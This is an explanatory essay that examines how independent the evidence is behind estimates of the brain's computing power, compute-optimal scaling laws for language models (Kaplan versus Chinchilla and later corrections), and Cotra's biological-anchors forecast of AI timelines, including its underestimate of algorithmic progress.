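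The limit method relies on the brain's energy supply, which physiologists can measure without knowing anything about synapses. Carlsmith calls the arguments behind it "an independent source of evidence", because they could hold even if the specific assumptions of the other methods were wrong. That is a fair description of the physics, but he gives three reasons for accepting the ceiling: the experts' confidence, the plausibility of the arguments, and, in the words of his shorter account, that "other methods generally point to lower numbers". Anyone who cites the ceiling in support of the mechanistic estimate therefore counts part of the mechanistic evidence twice. The ceiling is also far above 10¹⁵, and is equally consistent with a brain that needs 10¹² or 10¹⁹.

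The same people also contributed to several methods. The project grew out of mechanistic and functional arguments by Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy who now heads the AI company Anthropic. Christiano supplied one of the communication estimates and some of the arguments about energy. Carlsmith warns that the way he found his experts may have favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. He also had the impression that experts consistently lean towards either simple models or complex ones. If so, an expert who wrongly thinks that synapses are simple is likely to be wrong about the rest of the neuron too.

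The four methods therefore provide roughly two lines of evidence about the size of the figure, plus a loose upper limit. One line is counting signals, which includes the nine earlier estimates and most of the communication method. The other is scaling up from vision, which is weak evidence. The agreement around 10¹⁵ mostly reflects the signal count. Carlsmith doesn't treat the methods as independent confirmation of one another. He says his numbers "should be held lightly" and puts most weight on the mechanistic method. Quoting 10¹⁵ as a figure on which four methods converge overstates how independent the evidence is.

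### Much higher and much lower figures

The best-known argument for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, whose work Carlsmith discusses at length. They trained an artificial neural network to predict when a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from the cortex would fire. They needed a network with seven layers, which uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplying that by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, about two million times Carlsmith's middle estimate.

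This result is evidence against the premise that a neuron does little more than add up the spikes it receives. Much of the complexity came from one type of receptor in the dendrites, the branching fibres where a neuron receives signals. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed that receptor's effects from the simulation, a far smaller network with one hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith took the finding seriously but gave it little weight on its own. It came from a single unpublished study, a smaller network might have done as well, and the network had to predict individual spikes to the millisecond, which the brain's tasks may not require. Predicting a system can also take more computing power than the system itself could put to use, as when a supercomputer forecasts a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test in which a single living neuron would be taught to do something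 their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that it would succeed.

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, reached 1.075 × 10²¹ in 2015 by including the processing that dendrites and other parts of the neuron may do. Two older estimates that Carlsmith lists also come to 10²¹. Paul Thagard's counts interactions between proteins, and Jack Tuszynski's counts changes in microtubules, the tiny tubes that help a cell keep its shape. These three figures and the other estimate that includes dendrites agree to within about a factor of two, far more closely than the four methods do. This agreement is a coincidence and supports none of the figures, because the protein, microtubule and dendrite estimates count different things. Even if proteins perform 10²¹ useful operations per second, that is no reason to think that microtubules do, and if both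 did, the true total would be the sum of the two.

Carlsmith lists many other ways in which his range could be too low. For example, a computer might have to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, which would take at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The chance that at least one of these possibilities is true depends on how correlated they are. Ten possibilities with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance if they were independent, but only a 10% chance if all ten were true or false together. Carlsmith himself points out that a brain that does elaborate computing at its synapses is more likely to do it in its dendrites as well.

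People who argue for a figure below 10¹³ reject a different premise, that a computer has to imitate every neuron and synapse. Groups of neurons often seem to carry the same information many times over, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable. One study concluded that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A digital computer doesn't have to compensate for unreliable neurons, so it might need only those ten variables.

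Carlsmith also tried the mechanistic method on a machine whose computing power he already knew. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. This is the only check in the report against a known answer. It shows that counting parts can go wrong by many orders of magnitude when nobody knows which parts matter, though the brain estimate need not be too high by the same factor, since a neuron may do much more than a transistor. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive than the reasons for a higher one, but notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

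### What today's AI systems show

AI systems now provide evidence that does not depend on neuroscience. In 2020, Carlsmith's examples of tasks a brain can perform included writing a program to solve a complex software problem within an hour, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, within six hours. AI systems can now do work of this kind. A language model uses about two FLOPs per parameter (an adjustable number set during training) for each token, or fragment of text, it processes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 100 tokens a second therefore runs at about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of the mechanistic range. If solving the problem in time requires a thousand copies running at once, the total is 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

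If a machine can perform a task, its rate of computation is enough for that task. It would be hard to maintain that writing software at a human level takes 10²¹ FLOP/s when a machine does it with a tiny fraction of that. But Carlsmith's question covers everything a brain can do, including controlling a body and learning new skills from little practice, and a machine's success at mathematics doesn't show how much computing power those abilities require. Nor does a machine's failure at those abilities, because it may have enough computing power but lack the right training.

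A successful AI system running on 10¹³ FLOP/s would not show how much computing the brain itself does. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two long numbers in your head uses an enormous number of spikes, yet a computer does it in a single FLOP. If the brain does far more computing than its tasks require, Beniaguev's figure could be correct even though such a system works.

Running a system also takes much less computation than creating it. One image-recognition program that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. A computer as powerful as the brain may therefore be far too weak to produce, in a reasonable time, the software it would need to match the brain's abilities.

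## Scaling laws for training language models

A company that trains a large language model must divide a fixed amount of computation between the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. A larger model needs more computation for each token, so it can process fewer tokens on the same budget. Companies can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they first train many small models, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate. The two best-known studies of this kind found different optimal divisions, although the runs within each study agreed closely with one another.

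The formula predicts the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%. The usual formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five are constants that researchers estimate from their runs. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

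Training costs about

C ≈ 6ND

FLOPs: the two per parameter and token that it takes to run a model, plus about four more to work out how to adjust each parameter. With C fixed, doubling the model halves the data. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and substituting D = C/(6N) into that condition gives

best N ∝ C^a, where a = β/(α + β)

If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and with a hundred times as much compute, the model should be ten times as large and trained on ten times as much data. If a is 0.73, the model should be 29 times as large and trained on only 3.5 times as much data.

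### Kaplan's law and the settings behind it

The higher exponent, 0.73, was the first influential estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The losses fell along nearly straight lines on logarithmic graphs, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Over the next two years, companies built much larger models without using much more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

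Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of about 0.50. They suspected that Kaplan's team had mishandled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same long schedule for both short and long runs.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets, then corrected one setting at a time. R² measures how well a straight line on a logarithmic graph fits the best model sizes, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit.

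| Setup, each row adding a change | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb | R² of the two fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.998, 0.999 |
| Count the cost of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.998, 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.994, 0.993 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.999, 0.998 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.998, 0.997 |

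The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw measurements gave 0.88, which his team then adjusted for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates to its weights. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference.

Three other choices explain most of the gap. First, Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters of the embedding, a table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, because this gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". They also left out the computation in the last layer, which turns numbers back into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out the last layer understates a large model's computation by about 10% and a very small model's by about 90%. Second, nearly every run began with 3,000 steps of warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero. The warm-up used about 1.6 billion tokens.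 For some small models this was more than the best training run would use in total, so those models had to train for too long to get past it. Third, most runs used batches of about half a million tokens, which left the small models only a few hundred adjustments in a run of the best length.

All three choices distorted the results far more for small models than for large ones. Because the distortion faded smoothly as models grew, it changed the slope of the fitted line without scattering the points around it. On RefinedWeb, Kaplan's settings gave a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.85 for an exponent estimated at 0.50 in the last row. Switching datasets did not expose the error either, since the runs on both used the same settings.

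Checking the loss would have done little to reveal the errors. Porian and colleagues found that the best loss at each compute budget was nearly the same under Kaplan's settings as under the tuned ones. The poor settings raised the loss, but leaving out the last layer understated the compute used, and the two errors almost cancelled.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained the gap mostly by algebra. They found that the models in Hoffmann's study closely followed

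total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N now leaves out the embedding. By this formula the embedding makes up 83% of a model with a million other parameters, half of one with about ten million, and under 4% of one with 1.5 billion. Pearce and Song substituted this into Hoffmann's loss formula, simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes and fitted a line as Kaplan had. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs twice. Counting all parameters gave 0.49, and leaving out the embedding gave 0.74.

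Pearce and Song tried to explain Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73, which the parameter count alone nearly reproduces. Porian and colleagues started from the raw exponent of 0.88 and needed the warm-up and tuning as well. The two teams' agreement about the parameter count is good evidence because one derived the effect from Hoffmann's results and the other measured it in new runs. Both also found that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause.

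### Three approaches, one set of runs

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways. In the first, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which one had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the second, they trained models of many sizes on each of nine compute budgets. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses plotted against the logarithm of model size and used its lowest point to estimate the best size. In the third, they fitted all five constants of the loss formula to the final losses from the first two.

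The exponents were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Hoffmann and colleagues called the predictions comparable, and all three contradicted Kaplan's result. The table gives the recommended number of training tokens under each approach for three model sizes.

| Parameters | First approach | Second approach | Third approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 27 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
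| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 27 trillion | 94 trillion |

The three approaches differed almost only in how they fitted the data. The third used the runs from the first two. All the runs had the same basic architecture and a learning-rate schedule matched to their length, and the main ones used text from a single collection. All three approaches also assumed that the best model size follows a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues knew this was doubtful, because the slope changed when they fitted the smallest, middle or largest third of the compute budgets. They repeated the second approach on web pages and on computer code and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53, so an error specific to the main text collection is unlikely.

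Given its stated uncertainty, the third approach did not really agree with the others. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the third approach and 0.488 to 0.502 for the first. If the two estimates are treated as independent measurements, like those in Bailey's comparison of physicists' results, they differ by at least seven combined standard errors. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the lower value to the changing slope and to their fitting method, which gave less weight to small runs.

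In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found a simpler reason. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a chart in Hoffmann's paper that showed each run as a coloured dot. They converted the chart into a format that stores each dot's position and colour, then read the model size and computation from the position and the loss from the colour. This recovered 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five runs whose models had very little training data for their size and refitted the formula to the other 240.

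| | E | A | B | α | β | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Hoffmann's team fitted the constants with a program that adjusts them step by step until the fit stops improving. They set it to minimise the average error over the runs instead of the total, which made each measured improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. A lead author later confirmed this. Rounding the fitted β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate, inflating the penalty for limited data by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

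The same fault made the interval far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by refitting the formula to 100 random subsets of the runs and measuring how much the answers varied. Each refit also stopped early, close to its starting point, so the answers barely varied. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained an interval about 50 times as wide. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so one as narrow as Hoffmann's would have required about 600,000 runs, 2,500 times the 240 in the new fit.

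The corrected exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, is consistent with the first two approaches. Like them, the refitted formula gives a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at the scale of DeepMind's largest models, whereas the original third fit implied about 70. Approaches that use the same runs should agree if the fitting is sound, so the disagreement was a useful warning. Their agreement after the correction is evidence about the fitting, but little evidence about whether the runs were representative.

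### A bias in the most popular approach

Many laboratories have adopted Hoffmann's second approach because it needs only simple curve fitting. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. Czech, Xu and colleagues tested the approach on artificial data calculated from a loss formula, without noise, so they knew the exact answer.

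The approach found the true minimum exactly when α and β were equal. When they were unequal, the valley was steeper on one side than the other, and the bottom of the fitted parabola missed the true minimum. With Hoffmann's published constants, the approach recommended up to 5% too few tokens. With α and β more unequal, the shortfall reached 23%. The estimates were off by the same factor at every budget, so they still fell on a perfectly straight line with the right slope, and nothing in the fit suggested a problem.

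A second bias arises when the model sizes tested on a given budget are not centred on the best size, which researchers don't know in advance. If the centre drifts as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too. In simulations that combined this drift with unequal α and β, the recommended amount of data was off by up to 35%. Czech and colleagues saw signs of off-centre sampling in the published curves from Hoffmann, DeepSeek and Llama 3, Meta's family of models.

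Czech and colleagues also estimated the cost of these errors for the largest Llama 3 model, which had a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The second approach led to about 60% more data than the third, and therefore to a model that was too small. This wasted 6.5% of the computation, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Most of the waste came from flaws in the actual test runs. When they removed off-centre runs and budgets with no clear valley, the two approaches gave nearly identical answers.

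A 60% error wastes only 6.5% of the computation because the loss curve is nearly flat near its minimum, but the waste grows much faster further out. By Besiroglu's refitted formula, Gopher's limited size (280 billion parameters) added 0.05 to its loss, and its limited data (300 billion tokens) added 0.13. A model with a better balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the computation.

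Czech and colleagues assume that Hoffmann's loss formula is correct, so they can't detect an error in it. Their work also suggests that the agreement on 0.51 may be partly due to luck, because they got exponents of 0.56 to 0.57 when they fitted the same formula to 217 of Hoffmann's runs, all with budgets below 10²¹ FLOPs.

### From small runs to large ones

A fitted law's accuracy within the range of model sizes and compute budgets used to fit it is weak evidence of its accuracy beyond that range. With 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is within Kaplan's range, Kaplan's law gives an optimal model size of 1.3 billion parameters and Hoffmann's first approach gives about 0.85 billion, a factor of 1.5 apart. With nearly 7,000 times as much compute, they give about 820 billion and 67 billion, a factor of 12 apart.

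Hoffmann and colleagues tested their extrapolation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used about as much computation as DeepMind had spent on Gopher, nearly 200 times the largest budget in their second approach. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every collection of text they tried. The test was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better method of adjusting its parameters, and it could not show whether 40 billion parameters would have been better than 70 billion. But it could have shown that the prediction was wrong, which fitting the same runs a fourth way would not have done.

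The most accurate recent forecasts predict the loss of a large model from smaller ones trained by the same recipe. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers of the Delphi models recorded a forecast in advance for their largest run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less computation than the run. *Universal scaling law* (2026) makes a similar prediction for MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The fitted curve extends about 130-fold in computation and ends within 0.3% of the actual loss. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers made the prediction after the run and fitted their curve partly to three early measurements from it.

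An error of 0.3% is larger than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly. Microsoft's own fit for this series of models is

L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10²²)^(−0.177)

At a budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs, lowering the loss by 0.3% would take about 12% more computation.

The same formula shows how much an extrapolation depends on its assumed form. Kaplan's formula relating loss to computation had no floor, so it implied that loss would keep falling towards zero. Suppose a curve of that kind has the same value and slope as Microsoft's formula at 10²² FLOPs. Within a factor of ten on either side, the two curves differ by no more than about 2%. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, the curve without a floor is 23% below Microsoft's and already under 0.696, the lowest loss Microsoft's formula allows. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that the error band around such a forecast widens with distance but is only valid if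 the assumed form is right.

Forecasts also fail when the large run differs from the small ones in more than size. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) describes fits to runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, Hoffmann's formula typically missed the loss by 0.24 and Kaplan's by 0.37, while the fits implied errors of about 0.05. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trace part of this problem to the formula's assumption that model size and data affect the loss separately. Letting the two interact cut the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. *InfoLaw* (2026) covers training on repeated text of mixed quality. In that setting, a traditional law fitted to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters predicted too low a loss for larger ones.

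Experience with small models is therefore mixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when built from small models. The forecasts for Delphi and MAI-Base-2 succeeded with careful, consistent recipes, and developers may be less likely to publish failures.

### Why predicting loss is not predicting abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. By Hoffmann's formula, with Besiroglu's constants, Chinchilla's loss is only 1.3% lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla's score was also higher than the 63.4% that 73 forecasters had predicted for the best model as of June 2023, more than a year later.

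Abilities can also change abruptly while loss changes smoothly. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it about once in 170 attempts. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish it about once in eight. Porian and colleagues note that most of the abilities people care about do not appear in models as small as theirs, and that further training for a specific task may disrupt the regular patterns seen in loss.

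Researchers can also fit a curve directly to test scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports predictions for runs up to 6.7 times larger than those in the fit, with an average error below three percentage points. The best forecasts of loss extrapolate much further. The researchers also left out runs that scored less than five points above random guessing, because those scores were too erratic, so the method can't predict when a model will first acquire an ability. The Direct Approach to AGI timelines uses Hoffmann's scaling law to forecast what AI will be able to do. Any such forecast needs a further assumption about how loss relates to ability, and agreement about loss can't test that assumption.

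### How much the agreement on equal scaling is worth

Several laboratories have estimated the exponent from their own runs. Porian and colleagues got 0.50 and 0.52 with tuned settings. Meta's figure for Llama 3 implies 0.46. DeepSeek reported values near Hoffmann's on its main dataset but 0.58 on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's models saw the same text more than once in the OpenWebText2 runs. Google also found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

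These results are much more independent of one another than Hoffmann's three approaches, because the laboratories used different code, text and training settings. A mistake like Kaplan's could explain their agreement only if it occurred in all of them. Their methods are less independent, since Meta, DeepSeek and Porian's team all looked for the minimum of a loss curve at each compute budget, as in Hoffmann's second approach. Porian's team used a more flexible curve than a parabola, which avoids one of the biases that Czech and colleagues found.

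The agreement is strong enough to rule out an exponent of 0.73, especially since researchers can now reproduce that figure by repeating Kaplan's choices. As with Perrin's values for Avogadro's number, it is weaker evidence for the second digit of the exponent. If two developers start with the same model at 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and scale it up with exponents of 0.46 and 0.54, one model will be 2.3 times as large as the other at 10²⁶ FLOPs, and their ratios of tokens to parameters will differ by a factor of more than five. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their corrected fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at budgets of that size.

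## Compute-based AGI timelines

Several forecasters have used training computation to predict when AI will match people at almost all mental work. They estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system and how fast developers are approaching that amount.

The best-known forecast of this kind is the biological anchors report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She announced it in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Her median estimate was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

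### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra took the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough for human-level intelligence. She looked for amounts that might correspond to "training" a brain and called them anchors. Each anchor is an estimate of the computation needed with 2020 algorithms. The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary of the report, *Grokking bioanchors* (2022). The weights come from *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who experimented with Cotra's spreadsheet.

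| Anchor | What training takes | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples lasting 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
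| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples lasting 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation all animals have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of Alexander's figures.

Cotra based the lifetime anchor on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, the middle of Carlsmith's range. Over 10⁹ seconds of growing up, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. She raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because such a low figure implied that existing AI projects should already have had a good chance of success. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and by 10⁵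 FLOP/s per animal, assuming that the average animal's brain does about as much computation as a nematode worm's.

The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. Cotra assumed that AI would need ten times the brain's computing power, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and a model with about 10¹⁵ parameters. Scaling laws suggested that such a model would need about 10¹⁴ training examples. If each example lasts H seconds, then

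training computation = 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁴ × H = H × 10³⁰ FLOP

H is the horizon, roughly how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The result of playing a slot machine is known in a second, but the result of starting a company may take ten years. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of Cotra's three horizon ranges are 32 seconds, 9 hours and 1 year, which give 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP, close to the medians in the table. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

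Even these six guesses overlap. Five depend on the brain's computing power, and four use the same scaling laws to work out how much training data a model needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* passes on a reader's comment about another common input, Cotra's estimate of how much less efficient AI is than the brain.

### One forecast of what developers can afford

Cotra compared all six anchors' compute requirements with essentially the same forecast of growth in effective compute, which she made by multiplying three trends. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result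 roughly every two to three years. Only this last trend varied between anchors, in its exact speed and its eventual limit.

The combined model put the chance of transformative AI at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

If growth is steady, the waiting time is

years = log(gap) / log(growth per year)

where the gap is the requirement divided by the effective compute available now. Measured from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude leads to about the medium-horizon anchor, and a gap of 18 leads to the evolution anchor.

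| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| 18 | 45.2 | 32.4 | 17.5 |

A mistake in the growth rate changes the wait for every anchor in the same proportion, whereas misjudging the number of animals in evolutionary history would have made only Cotra's evolution anchor wrong. Raising growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year cuts each wait by 46%. Changing the weights on the anchors cannot correct for a wrong growth rate.

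In 2022, Alexander was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although the underlying estimates of the requirement spanned 17 orders of magnitude. He asked whether the anchors agreed because their dates were right. The formula explains the agreement. At 2.5-fold annual growth, making the requirement a thousand times larger adds only 7.5 years, so even wildly different requirements produce fairly similar dates. This is a strength if the growth rate is right, because a poor guess at the requirement changes the date little. But it also means that the agreement among the anchors is almost no evidence that the growth rate is right.

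Alexander tested the model by changing several settings at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to 2065. This made the model look less sensitive to its settings than it was, because the changes partly offset each other. He had sped up algorithmic progress, which brings the date forward, but had also slowed the fall in prices and lowered the cap on spending, which push it back.

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, forecast several quantities close to Cotra's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) kept Cotra's anchors but replaced her trends with the superforecasters' median answers, which moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and compute prices to halve every 4.1 years. Only their trend for algorithmic progress was faster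 than Cotra's, with the compute needed for a given result halving every 1.6 years, though they were asked only about image classification. At these rates, effective compute grows about twofold a year. Their forecast of $35 million for the largest training run by the end of 2024 was already too low when Hadshar wrote.

Cotra's own range was narrower. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her median was 2090 with conservative settings and 2040 with aggressive ones.

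### The error in algorithmic progress

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander compared Cotra's inputs, and those of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that built on hers, with Epoch AI's measurements of the years since 2020. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly close on spending and hardware prices. Their big mistake was about algorithms, which they assumed would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year but which became 3.0 times as efficient. They had also left out the trend towards longer training runs, a smaller error in the same direction.

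Alexander says the models expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's doubling times imply slower growth, about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, and Davidson's original settings also give about 2.5-fold. The choice of dates may explain part of the difference. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to jump from about $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, and with that jump included, her forecast averages about 3.5-fold a year from 2020 to 2035. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 77% of the gap between forecast and actual growth if the forecast is taken as 3.6-fold, but only 58% if it is taken as 2.5-fold.

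Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The best model from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. The computation required had therefore halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year.

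Other evidence seemed to support that figure, but it all came from narrow, well-defined tasks. Programs for solving a standard set of optimisation problems had halved their running time every 13 months, and a 2013 study of six areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra thought the reliance on narrow tasks made the figures too optimistic, since researchers can work directly on a benchmark but can't test themselves against a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She therefore assumed slower progress.

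Cotra should have adjusted the figure from image classifiers in the opposite direction. Alexander reports that later research found measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest gains, while the most advanced AI systems still had plenty of room for improvement. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in algorithmic progress, and the rest was already in the image-classifier figure.

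A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much this input matters. The dates below use her forecasts of spending and prices but leave out her limits on algorithmic gains.

| Anchor | Date if efficiency doubles every 2.5 years | Date if efficiency triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2032 |
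| Long horizon | 2054 | 2036 |
| Evolution | 2070 | 2041 |

Every anchor had given too late a date for the same reason, which can't be seen from the first column. The second column also has problems. The lifetime anchor's date has passed, which is good evidence against that anchor, and the evolution anchor's date assumes that algorithms become ten billion times as efficient between 2020 and 2041. Cotra's overall median was later than most of the dates in the first column because she put a wide range around each requirement, used slower algorithmic progress for some anchors, and gave a 10% probability to all the anchors being too low.

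The measurements show that, by the model's own logic, its estimate should have been much earlier than 2052, though the true date is still unknown.

### How well algorithmic progress is measured now

The figure of threefold a year is also uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at models that reached a given score with less training computation than any before them, and finds that the computation needed halves about every two months. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares successive versions of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, at the same level of computation. Its data points range from almost no gain to tenfold a year, and its best guess is about fourfold, "with high uncertainty, given very low sample size".

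*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* instead adds up the gains from individual inventions. It attributes a two- or threefold gain to a design that uses only part of the model for each token, and a gain of less than 1.5-fold to five other well-known improvements combined.

Different estimates of algorithmic progress lead to very different forecasts. Suppose physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured. Closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would then take 15 years if algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year, 12 years at threefold, 10 years at fourfold and 5 years at sixtyfold.

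Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Matching a score another developer has already reached is probably easier than setting a new record. Paul Christiano's comparison of chess programs shows that the level of performance matters too. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. The gain is far larger for the 2015 standard, because the old algorithms basically can't reach it on any realistic computer. A single yearly multiplier is therefore a simplification, however carefully researchers measure it.

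### Davidson's model and the Direct Approach

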